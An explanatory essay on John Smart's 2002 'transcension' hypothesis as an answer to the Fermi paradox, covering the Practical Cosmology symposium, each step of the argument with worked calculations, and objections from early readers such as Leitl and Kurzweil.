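# John Smart's 2002 Essay "Answering the Fermi Paradox"

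## The question and the June 2002 symposium

"Answering the Fermi Paradox: Exploring the Mechanisms of Universal Transcension" is an essay by the futurist John Smart that went online in early June 2002. Smart proposes that we see no sign of other civilizations because they leave. In *Practical Cosmology*, Prisco (2002) summarized the essay for a mailing list on 27 June: soon after a civilization learns to contact others or expand outwards, it learns how to leave space-time for a more attractive environment, and does so.

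Smart calls this departure transcension. He later revised the essay, so Prisco's few lines are better evidence of what it claimed in 2002 than Smart's own retellings, but they don't specify the direction of the departure. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) says that advanced intelligence moves inward, into the ever smaller and denser domains of "inner space", until it reaches something like a black hole at the physical limit. He held this view by May 2003 at the latest, when he gave a talk at Stanford. Chou's notes on the talk, in *John Smart*, include both inner space and black holes.

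### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of other civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, so even if technology arises rarely, one would expect it to have arisen elsewhere long ago.

Enrico Fermi never published anything about the paradox named after him. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traced the name to a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. The conversation had turned to flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men carried off New York City's trash cans, when Fermi asked something like "Where is everybody?" The wording is uncertain because the evidence consists of letters that Eric Jones collected in 1984 from the three surviving people who had been there. One of them, Herbert York, recalled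 Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or "always judged to be not worth the effort", or that technological civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it. None of the three recalled Fermi doubting that extraterrestrials exist.

Smart's answer is close to Fermi's second suggestion, but adds a reason why the journey would never seem worth making. The difficulty is the word "always" in York's recollection, and Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later showed how much depends on it.

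Hart argued in 1975 that intelligent beings anywhere in the galaxy would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it, as people have colonized the Earth. He concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist." He sorted the alternatives into four groups and rejected them all: physical explanations (the travel is infeasible), sociological ones (they chose not to come), temporal ones (they have not had time), and the possibility that they came but are not here to be seen now. Smart's proposal looks sociological under this scheme. Smart would probably object, since he thinks of transcension as a stage of development that every civilization reaches, much as an embryo reaches adulthood, which leaves little room for choice. The label "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, in a paper by David Stephenson that gave Hart's conclusion as the first and simplest answer.

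In 1980, Tipler replaced the colonists in the argument with machines. A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that travels to another planetary system, builds copies of itself from the material it finds there, and sends the copies on to further systems. The number of probes grows exponentially. If every probe made two copies, there would be more probes than stars in the galaxy in fewer than forty generations. The senders pay only for the first probe, and after that the main limit is travel time. Tipler estimated that exploring or colonizing the whole galaxy would take less than 300 million years, using rockets of the kind that already existed.

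The possibility of machines that repair and copy themselves removes several easy answers to Fermi's question. Living travelers might not survive the trip, or might tire of it after a few hundred worlds, and a civilization might collapse before its settlers got far. In theory, the machines would avoid these problems and could go on spreading after their builders were extinct.

It also means that one exception is enough. Mark Walker, a philosopher who had his own paper on the subject in the same symposium as Smart, put this into a formula that he shared with the mailing list on 10 June 2002. Walker (2002) modeled his "Fermi Equation" on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying a chain of factors:

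`N = N* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fm × fd`

Here N is the number of civilizations whose ships or probes have reached the Earth, and N* is the number of stars within traveling distance. The next four terms are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per star, the fraction of those on which life evolves, and the fraction of those on which intelligence follows. The term fm is the fraction of intelligent species with the technology to reach the Earth, and fd is the fraction of these that want to. Since N appears to be zero and N* is enormous, at least one of the other terms must be very small. Walker thought Tipler should have counted stars beyond this galaxy as well, because older civilizations might have had a head start of five billion years.

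Smart's explanation depends almost entirely on the last term. Suppose that one star in a million gives rise to a civilization able to send probes. The galaxy would then have produced 200,000 such civilizations, and transcension explains the empty sky only if all of them went inward before any released a self-replicating probe. If 99.9 percent did so, the other 200 could still fill the galaxy, so Smart's argument requires transcension to be literally "Universal," as his title calls it.

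Not everyone agrees that there is a puzzle to solve. Gray regards Hart's reasoning as an ordinary *reductio ad absurdum* with shaky premises: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that they would colonize the Earth, and that the galaxy would then stay colonized for millions or billions of years. He also points out that astronomers had searched little of the 1 to 10 GHz radio window usable from the ground. Surveys covering much of the sky had examined 0.3 GHz of it, and targeted searches of 800 stars had examined 2 GHz. The debate had practical consequences, because Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off NASA's search program in 1981. Ćirković (2009) reviewed the literature in *Fermi's Paradox* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Gray, finding the problem "more puzzling and disturbing than ever."

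Gray seems right about the history, and right that silence on a few radio bands proves little. But the argument from probes doesn't depend on radio, and it requires only one civilization able and willing to send them. Whether any would be willing is guesswork. Ćirković (2002) remarked in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* that even the most fervent supporters of von Neumann probes do not claim that advanced civilizations must use them. If Gray's doubts are sound, transcension might still happen, but the empty sky would not be evidence for it.

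### Smart in 2002

Smart was a writer, not an astronomer, and came to this question from the study of accelerating technological change. According to Edge's short biography, *John Smart*, he started the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999 to explore accelerating change across many disciplines. He also founded a nonprofit devoted to the same subject, in 2002 according to Chou's notes, though Smart himself has given the date as 2003.

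The thesis concerned the technological singularity. The term usually refers to the arrival of machine intelligence that surpasses human intelligence, an event that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made famous in a 1993 essay. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, defined it by speed, as a point some 20 to 140 years away at which technological change in our local environment becomes "effectively instantaneous from the perspective of current biological humanity." He did not share the common view that whatever follows must be incomprehensible to people living now. In the Stanford talk of May 2003, he listed the technological singularity as "effective machine consciousness" and dated it to about 2060. The two definitions are broadly compatible if conscious machines take over invention and work at machine speed.

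The 2001 article also contains much of the reasoning that the Fermi essay relies on. Smart divided the Earth's history into epochs according to what did the information processing: atoms and molecules, then DNA and cells, then neurons, then the patterns of thought that people pass to one another, and finally technology. He claimed that each needed less space, matter, energy and time than the one before to perform a given computation. Digital computers had repeated the pattern within a century as they moved from mechanical parts to electromechanical ones, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He concluded that information processing escapes the limits to growth that stop a population of bacteria, because it can always move to a new material. In 2001 he wrote only that so fast a local change must have some "profound and as-yet-unclarified Universal effect." In the Fermi essay,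 fifteen months later, he in effect proposed what that was.

### The symposium on "Practical Cosmology"

The occasion was an online symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an electronic journal of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to pass beyond their biological limits. Its editor-in-chief was Walker, then a research associate at Trinity College in the University of Toronto. On 1 February 2002, Walker (2002) invited contributions on "Practical Cosmology" in *A Call for Papers*. He defined this field as the study of the role of intelligence in the evolution of the universe. His sample questions included whether advanced civilizations could build on a cosmological scale, whether intelligence could outlast entropy, and how many sentient beings the universe could support. He also included a version of the Fermi paradox that assumes a lot: why do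 we not now see intelligence molding the universe?

Abstracts were due by 1 May and papers by 24 May, and the symposium was to run through June. Walker ended up releasing the papers in batches.

| Announced (2002) | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Milan Ćirković | Cosmological Forecast and its Practical Significance |
| 1 June | Nick Bostrom | Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development |
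| 8 June | John Smart | Answering the Fermi Paradox: Exploring the Mechanisms of Universal Transcension |
| 8 June | Mark Walker | The Fermi Paradox: Does the Answer Lie in a Missing Science? |
| 10 June | Eric Kansa | Social Complexity and Flamboyant Display in Competition: More Thoughts on the Fermi Paradox |
| 14 June | Osher Doctorow | The Living Universe |

The exact day Smart's essay appeared is not recorded, but Walker's announcements narrow it to about a week. *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (Walker, 2002), posted on 1 June, listed only the papers by Ćirković and Bostrom. *Practical Cosmology Papers* (Walker, 2002), posted a week later, listed four, with Smart's third. The second message also opened the discussion by inviting readers to post comments to the Extropians mailing list, with subject lines beginning "Practical Cosmology". Max More, a leading figure among the transhumanists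 who called themselves Extropians, had agreed to this use of the list. Walker added Kansa's paper on 10 June and announced Doctorow's, the sixth and last, four days later.

Three of the six papers have the Fermi paradox in their titles. The two that opened the symposium were instead about what humanity ought to do with the apparently empty space. Bostrom's, on what is lost by delaying its settlement, became by far the best known of the six. Ćirković measured the success of a civilization by its total of "observer-moments", roughly the number of observers multiplied by how long and how fully each of them experiences anything. Astronomers had recently found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which will eventually carry distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A civilization that wants a high total should therefore begin colonizing other stars, and ultimately other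 galaxies, early. This case for early colonization came just before Smart's essay, in which he claimed that no mature civilization expands outward.

Walker's call had raised the possibility of a special volume of the journal, but Smart's essay did not appear in one in the first sixteen months. The contents list of the Journal of Evolution and Technology (2003), which covers volume 1 (March 1998) through volume 13, number 2 (October 2003), includes only one of the six symposium papers, Ćirković's, as volume 12, dated September 2002. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, Smart's nonprofit, gives the essay's source in *Articles and Books* as the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, June 2002, with no volume number. This citation is accurate, but readers could easily mistake the essay for a regular article in a peer-reviewed journal. It was a symposium paper on the journal's website, and Walker's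 call and announcements do not mention referees.

### Earlier forms of the idea

*A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013), following the physicist Stephen Webb, credits Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of astronautics, with discovering the paradox in 1933, before Fermi's lunch conversation. Universe Today, an astronomy news site, suggests that Tsiolkovsky was perhaps also the first to connect it with transcension, citing a 1932 essay in which he wrote that older species elsewhere had reached a "perfect intelligence" still millions of years ahead of humanity.

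The essays that the site quotes do not really support this. Tsiolkovsky wrote that the technical power of perfected beings lets them reach other heavenly bodies, and he supposed that they had perhaps been visiting one another for a long time. In 1933 he asked why none had visited Earth, and answered that the time had not yet come, just as European ships had taken many millennia to reach Australia and the Americas. He thought they had sent no sign because our instruments were too weak to perceive one, and because such knowledge might harm creatures at our level. These arguments are closer to the later "zoo hypothesis", which holds that advanced civilizations deliberately leave us alone, than to the idea that such civilizations turn inward.

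A scale that the cosmologist John Barrow proposed in 1998 is closer to Smart's argument. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev had expected advanced civilizations to show their growth in ever larger engineering works. Barrow noticed that people had gained far more from mastering small things than large ones, and he ranked civilizations downward, from those that manipulate objects of their own size, through those that engineer genes, molecules, atoms and elementary particles, to a last type able to manipulate the structure of space and time. Barrow's scale runs in the same direction as Smart's argument and ends at a similar point, but it only ranks abilities. It doesn't predict that every civilization will acquire them, or that those that do will disappear.

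The disappearance was familiar from fiction. Smart has named the novelists Vinge, Iain M. Banks and David Brin as forerunners. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the characters in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) are in suspended animation when the human singularity seems to take place. Species in Banks's Culture stories tend eventually to "Sublime", which takes them beyond matter, though a few keep an interest in the world they have left. Brin came closest to Smart's version with *Heaven's Reach* (1998), in which races leave the universe through black holes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence* entry notes a sly hint in that novel that they may only be feeding themselves into a cosmic recycling system. Prisco, who read Smart's essay in the month it appeared, thought of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which a species called the Transmuters has left in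 much the same way.

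## The argument, step by step

Smart's argument begins with a supposed trend in the history of the universe and ends with a prediction for radio astronomers. It is surprisingly hard to tell how much of it was in the June 2002 essay.

### The versions of the essay

The original was a web page, and Walker gave its address when he announced the last of the six papers. Within hours of the essay's own announcement, the novelist Damien Broderick complained about one of its terms, MEST, which stands for matter, energy, space and time. His message, *Re: Practical CosmologyPapers* (Broderick, 2002), also describes the paper as "long and complex". Prisco's summary of a few lines followed on 27 June.

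The next record is of a talk Smart gave at Stanford on 20 May 2003. Chou (2003) wrote up his notes on it that summer in *Understanding the Singularity*, filling gaps from Smart's website and a booklet that came with an audio CD. The notes are therefore a fair guide to Smart's position in 2003, but not a transcript.

The fullest short statement of the argument is an abstract from a later revision. A commenter called iPan pasted it under an online Crowdsignal poll, *Is space exploration a good use of taxpayer money?*, without naming Smart or the essay. The attribution rests on the wording, but phrases like "universal transcension" and "developmental singularity" leave little doubt that it is Smart's. The abstract cites works from 2004 and 2008, so it cannot be the 2002 text. It also uses STEM, the letter order Broderick had recommended, instead of MEST. Smart mentions sixty years of attempted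 answers to the Fermi paradox, which points to a date around 2010. In 2011 he drafted a successor, "The Transcension Hypothesis", which the Acceleration Studies Foundation lists as an update of the 2002 essay.

| Step of the argument | June 2002 (Prisco, Broderick) | May 2003 (Chou) | Revised abstract (2008 or later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The most complex systems occupy ever smaller regions | – | Yes | Yes |
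| 2. Each new kind of system computes with less matter, energy, space and time | The term MEST only | Yes | Yes, as STEM |
| 3. Machine intelligence speeds this up | – | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The limit is the density of a black hole | Departure from space-time, without black holes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Distant space has little left to teach | A "more attractive environment" elsewhere | In part | Yes |
| 6. Probes transcend on the way or never leave | – | – | Yes |
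| 7. Stray radio signals stop abruptly | – | – | Yes |

The gaps do not prove much, because Prisco was summarizing a long paper in a sentence and Chou wrote down only the heading of a slide on the Fermi paradox. Smart had also argued for the first three steps in his 2001 article, so they were almost certainly in the essay. Our only source for the probes and the radio signals is the revision, so he may have added them later.

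### Smaller and faster

According to Smart, the most complex things in the universe have occupied smaller and smaller regions over time, from galaxies to stars, habitable planets, living cells, nervous systems, human culture and computers. At Stanford he listed eight "substrates", meaning kinds of system that process information. The list began with galaxies and subatomic particles and ended with one that did not exist yet, which he called "AI-Hyperconscious".

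This ranking doesn't quite work by size, since an animal is bigger than a cell and a culture that spans a continent is bigger than a brain. Smart means the resources that a system needs for each computation. "MEST compression" is his name for a trend he had already described in 2001, in which each new leading system needs less matter, energy, space and time. 33rd Square's *John Smart Talks Digital Twins, AI and STEM Compression* (2013) compares it to "ephemeralization", the designer Buckminster Fuller's word for doing more and more with less and less.

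Smart took his numbers from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures a system's complexity by its energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of it per second. Chou recorded these values from Smart's slide, which cited Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001). An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.

| System | Energy rate density (erg per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.5 |
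| Stars | 2 |
| Early planets | 75 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Animals | 20,000 |
| Human brains | 150,000 |
| Human culture | 500,000 |
| Internal combustion engines | about 10⁶ |
| Jet engines | about 10⁸ |
| Pentium chips | about 10¹¹ |

Two of these figures are easy to check. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so it emits about 2 ergs per second per gram. A brain runs on some 20 watts, or 2 × 10⁸ ergs per second, and weighs about 1,350 grams, so it uses about 150,000 ergs per second per gram, roughly 75,000 times the Sun's rate.

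The Pentium figure is more doubtful. It comes to 10,000 watts per gram, but a Pentium of the late 1990s drew only a few tens of watts. At that rate, the chip would weigh a few milligrams, which is plausible for the thin layer of silicon that holds the transistors, but not for the whole chip, let alone a complete computer. The brain's figure, by contrast, covers the whole organ.

There is also a gap between what Chaisson measures and what Smart claims. For a system that computes, the two are related like this:

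`energy rate density = (computations per second per gram) × (energy per computation)`

MEST compression requires the energy used per computation to fall. Chaisson's measure can still rise if the number of computations per gram grows faster than the energy per computation falls, which is roughly what happened with microchips. But the measure also rises when a machine burns more fuel. A jet engine scores several hundred times higher than a human brain, although it is not a better computer. The table therefore fits Smart's trend, but it isn't evidence of rising efficiency, which is the part of the trend that matters.

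Smart told the Stanford audience that everything has limits except computation, and he cited the physicist Rolf Landauer. Landauer is best known for showing that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This limit does not refute Smart, because a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy, but it does apply to every computer of the kind that produced his trend.

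### Machine intelligence and the year 2060

So far the process has depended on biological evolution and human engineers, both slow compared with electronics. Smart expected machines to take over the work. One of his examples was evolutionary computation, in which a program tries millions of designs and keeps the best. He described a winged model with electronic muscles, mounted on a pole, that learned to fly in three hours.

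Smart got his date of 2060 for the technological singularity by counting through a series of shrinking periods. The slide that Chou copied starts in 1390 with a period of 110 years before the scientific revolution. Periods of 100, 90, 80 and 70 years follow, and so on down to two of ten years, the last ending in 2060. Any series that loses ten years at each step soon runs out, and its end date depends on where one draws the boundaries. Smart ends one scientific revolution in 1600, another in 1690, and the first computer revolution in 1990. Other boundaries would be just as reasonable and would give other dates. He called part of the scheme a "caricature".

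"Answering the Fermi Paradox" made fairly specific forecasts. In the mid-2040s, most people would still be unaware of what was coming, though hundreds of millions would sense it. Around 2060, an AI would claim to be self-aware. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), even the researcher Ege Erdil, who expected a longer wait than many, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in late 2026.

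The argument about the Fermi paradox depends on the interval between radio and machine intelligence being short everywhere, not on the 2060 date being right. A delay of a few centuries, or even a million years, would make no difference against a history of billions of years.

### Black holes as the destination

At Stanford Smart ran through the scales still available for computing, from the nanometer down through the femtometer, about the size of a proton, to the Planck length of 10⁻³⁵ meters, below which current physics breaks down. Gravity sets a limit before that. A mass M turns into a black hole if something squeezes it within the radius

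`r = 2GM/c²`

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. For the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, this gives about 9 millimeters, so the whole planet would have to fit inside a large marble.

Inner space is supposed to be the better place for a mind because a computer's parts would be closer together there. Light takes 43 thousandths of a second to cross the Earth. If the Earth's mass in computing matter were compressed to 18 millimeters across, just short of collapse, light would cross it in 60 trillionths of a second, and its parts could exchange signals about 700 million times as often.

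Engineers have packed ever more transistors into a gram of silicon, but they have not made the silicon itself denser. The Sun averages 1.4 grams per cubic centimeter, the Earth 5.5, a human brain about 1 and a silicon chip 2.3, so by this measure the increase ended with planets, over four billion years ago. The Earth compressed to the size of a marble would have a density of about 2 × 10²⁷ grams per cubic centimeter, some ten trillion times that of an atomic nucleus. In his revised abstract, Smart describes emergent systems as "rapidly approximating black hole-equivalent energy densities". This is understandable as a claim about the density of computation, but computers have not begun to approach a black hole's density of matter.

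The limit also depends on the amount of matter, because the density at which a mass collapses into a black hole is inversely proportional to the square of that mass. A black hole of a hundred million Suns has an average density less than twice that of water. A civilization could therefore reach its black hole by gathering an enormous amount of ordinary matter, but it would have to expand first.

Smart took the black hole seriously as a destination, and not just as a limit, because of an idea from the physicist Lee Smolin. Smithsonian Magazine's *Earth's Organisms Developed via Evolution* traces the idea to Bryce DeWitt and John Wheeler, who proposed that the singularity inside a black hole, where matter reaches infinite density, might expand into a new universe with different physics. Smolin added a form of natural selection. If the new universe's physics differs only slightly from its parent's,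 universes whose laws favor black holes will have more offspring, and most universes will eventually be good at making black holes.

In Smolin's version, stars produce the black holes that become new universes, and intelligence has no role. Smart gave intelligence a role when he asked at Stanford whether intelligent life is creating a local black hole that will "bounce" into a new universe, as a seed grows into an organism that makes new seeds. In the revised abstract, he compares the universe to a body and its local intelligences to the germline, the cells that pass on heredity. If this were true, it would explain why every civilization develops in the same direction, since universes that reliably produced such civilizations would have reproduced more successfully.

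Chou's notes refer to trillions of black holes in our universe, nearly all of them presumably the remains of stars, so a few more from civilizations would hardly change the number of offspring universes. Intelligence would instead have to improve the offspring, by passing something of itself through the singularity. Smart raised the possibility that black holes differ in the complexity of the universes they produce. But nobody has observed a black hole producing a universe, and no known mechanism would carry a civilization's knowledge through a black hole.

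If the transition happens, the civilization disappears behind the black hole's horizon, so the abstract describes such structures as "censored from universal observation". The civilization's gravity would remain, just as the Moon would keep its orbit if the Earth shrank to a marble of the same mass.

### The informational desert

Smart argues that a civilization that had compressed itself would have little to learn by sending something out to explore. He reasons that as an intelligence grows, it can simulate more and more of what it has not seen. In the revised abstract, he calls the distant parts of the universe an "informational desert", from which such an intelligence can create little new information or complexity. He made a version of this argument in the Stanford talk, where he predicted that after 2060 maps and computation would have "declining utility" in astronomy and geography.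 He also cited *Cosmic Discovery* (1981), in which the astronomer Martin Harwit argued that the universe has only a limited number of kinds of phenomena left to find.

Faster thinking would make travel even less attractive. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, a trip to the nearest star at the speed of light would feel like four million years.

The Acceleration Studies Foundation still holds that no behavior can be as adaptive in the long run as moving inward, with simulation increasingly replacing physical action. It also concedes that scientists have not yet validated several of the processes behind this claim.

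The claim that space is an information desert is convincing for stars and rocks. After studying a few thousand red dwarfs, a civilization would probably learn little from the next one. The claim is much less convincing for other civilizations, which Smart's answer to Fermi requires. He regards the details of evolution as unpredictable, so nobody could work out another planet's art or history by simulating it at home. Tipler saw contact with other civilizations as a possible motive for sending probes. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his argument that probes have advantages over radio for exchanging information with another species, among them that nobody has to guess the right frequency. A desert of information may also be rich in matter and energy, but whether a compressed civilization would want those is a separate dispute.

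### Why no probes arrive

Smart has to account for machines as well as their builders, because a self-replicating probe can keep going without curiosity. In the revised abstract, he divides probes by ability. One that can improve its own intelligence during flight would undergo the same compression as its makers and transcend soon after departure. Less complex ones "would not be sent for information-theoretic reasons", which presumably means the senders would learn too little from them.

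The physics of small black holes counts against the claim about clever probes. A probe between the stars has almost nothing to work with except its own mass. A one-tonne probe would make a black hole about a billionth of the size of a proton. If Stephen Hawking's theory of black-hole radiation is right, that black hole would evaporate in less than a ten-millionth of a second, releasing the energy of thousands of hydrogen bombs. A probe might still abandon its mission for its own simulations, but that is different from the fate Smart describes for civilizations. It would also leave the probe intact and drifting, perhaps towards an inhabited planetary system.

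Simple probes are harder for Smart to rule out. Bacteria have copied themselves for more than three billion years without becoming intelligent, and a machine could do the same if its designers left out any capacity to improve. Smart therefore has to assume that no civilization ever sends one for any reason other than information, such as religion, vanity or insurance against extinction. Eugen Leitl (2002), a mailing-list subscriber, raised this objection in reply to Prisco's summary, writing that transcension would have to sterilize the expanding wave of less advanced technology too.

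Smart could answer that civilizations have hardly any time to launch self-replicating probes. In his chronology for the Earth, mature nanotechnology arrives in the 2040s and the singularity around 2060, so people would have a decade or two when they could build a probe and would still want to. That makes a launch less likely on any one planet, but one could still happen somewhere.

### Crossing the galaxy at 30 kilometers per second

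The abstract also contains an error about how fast probes could spread. Smart, citing Beech (2008), says robot probes could cover the whole galaxy in two million years at 30 kilometers per second, about twice the speed of the New Horizons spacecraft. But that is a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so a probe would travel only 200 light-years in that time. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it would take about a billion years, 500 times the stated figure. Crossing it in two million years would require five percent of the speed of light.

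Stopping at each star to build copies would add little time. At this speed a ten-light-year hop takes 100,000 years, so even a thousand-year stop at each star would lengthen the journey by only one percent. Nearby stars also drift past one another at tens of kilometers per second, about as fast as the probes travel, and this motion would help spread the probes.

The argument still holds after the correction, but with a much smaller margin. Citing Lineweaver (2004), Smart says that Earth-like planets formed somewhat closer to the galactic center one to three billion years before ours. Centauri Dreams (2014), reporting on a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, also puts the head start of older stars at several billion years. A civilization three billion years ahead could have covered the galaxy with slow probes and had two billion years left over. One a billion years ahead would only just have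 finished, but it could have reached Earth long before that, because the journey takes less than 300 million years even from the galactic center, some 27,000 light-years away.

Slow probes reduce the number of civilizations whose absence needs explaining. If two million years were enough to spread through the galaxy, any civilization slightly ahead of us should be here by now. With slow probes, only those with a lead of hundreds of millions of years should be. Faster probes would restore the original difficulty. Hal Finney, whom Walker quoted on the mailing list in June 2002, assumed that intelligent life could sweep through the galaxy in a million years or less, which requires at least a tenth of the speed of light.

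### Radio signals that stop

The last step is a prediction that astronomers could test. A civilization with early technology unintentionally leaks radio, television and radar signals into space, which Smart calls "radio fossils" in the revised abstract. If every such civilization soon enters its own developmental singularity, its signals must cease. Astronomers who monitored a number of planets leaking these signals should therefore see a predictable fraction of them fall silent. Smart thought this might confirm his hypothesis within a few decades.

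The test works only if civilizations are extremely common, and the faster they transcend, the more common they have to be. By Smart's dates, the Earth would leak radio signals for about 140 years, from the first broadcasting stations around 1920 to the singularity around 2060. If this is typical, and 200,000 civilizations have arisen at a steady rate over ten billion years, or one every 50,000 years, the chance that even one of them is leaking at a given time is about 1 in 350. To have ten leaking at once, the galaxy would need a new civilization every 14 years, or some 700 million in its history, which is about one for every 280 stars. Astronomers who had found all ten could then expect to see one go quiet every 14 years.

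Silence would not show where a civilization had gone, either. A civilization could go quiet because its broadcasters moved to cable or to weaker, better-aimed transmitters, or because of a war. In a model summarized on Astrobiology.com's *SETI & Technosignatures* page, rapid technological progress shortens a civilization's detectable phase to decades, after which it may live on in the galaxy undetected for a very long time. If many planets went silent at about the same stage, that would be evidence against war as the usual cause, since wars should happen at different stages. But the pattern would fit a universal switch to quieter technology just as well as it fits transcension.

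## Objections from the first readers onward

The earliest recorded objection to Smart's essay concerned the term MEST. On 8 June 2002, the day Walker announced the paper, Broderick told the Extropians list that MEST is one of the oldest buzzwords of Scientology, L. Ron Hubbard's movement, where the letters stand for the same four things. He had already urged Smart in private to drop it "right now". Broderick added that Smart was no Scientologist and that the point was trivial compared with the rest of the paper, but he feared hasty readers would take the whole paper for one of Hubbard's fantasies. He suggested STEM instead. Smart was still using MEST at Stanford a year later, but he eventually agreed to the change.

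The substantive objections came from people who were mostly arguing about the Fermi paradox in general. Finney, a programmer, complained on 10 June that the symposium papers were "curiously nearsighted" because they focused on why nobody had taken over our galaxy, when astronomers can see billions of others. He admitted that he had read only the opening paragraphs of some papers and skimmed others, so his complaint was hardly a judgment of Smart's essay in particular. The Virgo Cluster alone has about 2,500 galaxies within 60 million light-years, and a fast civilization could cross that distance in a small fraction of the age of the universe.

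Finney also worked out that a settled region should be roughly a sphere, growing at a large fraction of the speed of light. If its inhabitants enclosed every star to catch the light, we would see an empty void perhaps hundreds of millions of light-years wide, glowing in the far infrared at barely above the temperature of the cosmic background. He didn't know whether the observations allowed for such voids. Bostrom agreed that life able to spread through one galaxy would very likely go on to the rest. If they were right, Smart's rule has to hold in every galaxy from which travelers could have reached us by now.

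Prisco found Smart's idea interesting but preferred two others: that the galaxy's communication network runs on physics we do not yet understand, or that superior aliens are already here unseen, perhaps as nanomachines. Leitl (2002) replied the same day and liked none of the three. He thought that aliens who neither expand nor use much power would defy economics, game theory and Darwin, and that nanomachines would be hard to detect only if there were few of them. He said transcension needed "magic physics", which makes an argument difficult to falsify. He thought it far simpler to assume that intelligent life is very rare.

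The complaint about magic is fair to Prisco's summary, in which civilizations simply leave space-time, but less so to the idea of compression, which needs no new physics until its final stages.

### One exception is enough

Leitl's other objection was much more damaging. He wrote that a single culture that fails to transcend multiplies until others can detect it from very far away. Walker (2002), who was defending his own answer to the paradox, called this the "just one problem". He thought an uncolonized universe should puzzle us as much as an Earth-like planet where life had never left one continent.

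The size of the problem is easy to calculate. If there have been n civilizations, and each expands with probability q independently of the others, then

`chance that none expands = (1 − q)ⁿ`

If each of 1,000 civilizations has a 99 percent chance of turning inward, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 percent. For a 50 percent chance that none expands, each one's chance of expanding must be below about 0.07 percent. For a 95 percent chance, it must be below 0.005 percent. Including Finney's other galaxies lowers the limit further. If each galaxy in the Virgo Cluster has 1,000 civilizations, all old enough to have reached us, a 50 percent chance that none expands requires that fewer than one in 3.6 million does.

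Leitl's own answer has to meet the same standard. The expected number of expanding civilizations is the number of planets, times the chance that a planet produces a civilization, times q, the chance that a civilization expands. If either probability is small enough, we should expect to see no one. But a tiny probability is more plausible for chemistry than for behavior. If life begins only after a long chain of unlikely reactions, the odds could well be one in 10³⁰ per planet. It is harder to think of anything that would make intelligent beings behave so uniformly that almost none expand.

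A civilization also contains many parties who might launch a probe. When Samantha Atkins argued on the list that we can choose our behavior in this matter, Leitl asked which "we" she meant, since there were several billion people and she did not speak for him. Any ban on expansion needs enforcement, and he held that perfect enforcement over geological time is impossible. In his view, self-replicating agents expand unless something stops them. On this reasoning, n should count every group that ever has the means to build a probe, which could easily be thousands per civilization.

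The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same objection that autumn, from premises very close to Smart's, though he was discussing hiding in general and did not mention Smart. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) argued that technology accelerates so fast that a civilization needs only a few centuries to get from mechanical computers like Charles Babbage's to filling its region of space with intelligence. He could imagine one civilization deciding to stay invisible, but not millions or billions all doing so. He concluded that we are probably in the lead. He acknowledged that this sounds absurdly lucky, but reasoned that we would not be here to discuss it if another civilization had got here first.

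Leitl had already posted a version of this last point to the list, and it somewhat weakens the objection. If expanding civilizations travel at nearly the speed of light and wipe out whoever is in their way, their victims get little warning. A front that started 100 million light-years away and moved at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive only a million years after its departure became visible. Most observers would therefore see an empty sky even if exceptions were fairly common far away. But this explains the empty sky without any transcension, which is a problem for Smart's argument.

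### Smart's reply

Smart's defense is that the civilizations are not independent. In the abstract of *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he calls civilizations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures", which he says are "statistically very rare" late in the life cycle of any developing biological system. He compares the process to the growth of identical twins. The same program builds both twins, so the chance that both will have a heart can't be calculated by multiplying two independent probabilities.

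This does answer the arithmetic above. If there is a 30 percent chance that some law of development turns every civilization inward, there is at least a 30 percent chance that we would see no sign of any, whether there have been a thousand civilizations or a trillion. The dispute is then about whether such a law exists and how strictly it holds.

Biological development is fairly strict, but it sometimes fails, and it fails separately in each organism. The website of Evo-Devo Universe, a research community that Smart co-founded in 2008, describes human pregnancy as a classic example of growing stability, in which the rate of spontaneous abortion falls from 40 percent in the first week to 0.1 percent in week 42. If civilizations went wrong only at the lowest of these rates, the chance of no failures would be 37 percent among 1,000 civilizations and roughly one in 10⁸⁷ among 200,000.

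Smart used the embryo analogy again in his 2021 article, and a reader suggested that he was confusing development with survivorship bias, since genetic defects quickly eliminate the fetuses that have them. Smart answered that he was describing a "survivor curve", in which an organism becomes more stable as its regulatory networks mature. He thought this mattered more than the early weeding out of defects, but called that an intuition. Early losses don't weaken his answer to the Fermi paradox, because a civilization that destroys itself in its infancy sends no probes. Civilizations that survive, prosper and then depart from the path he predicts would weaken it.

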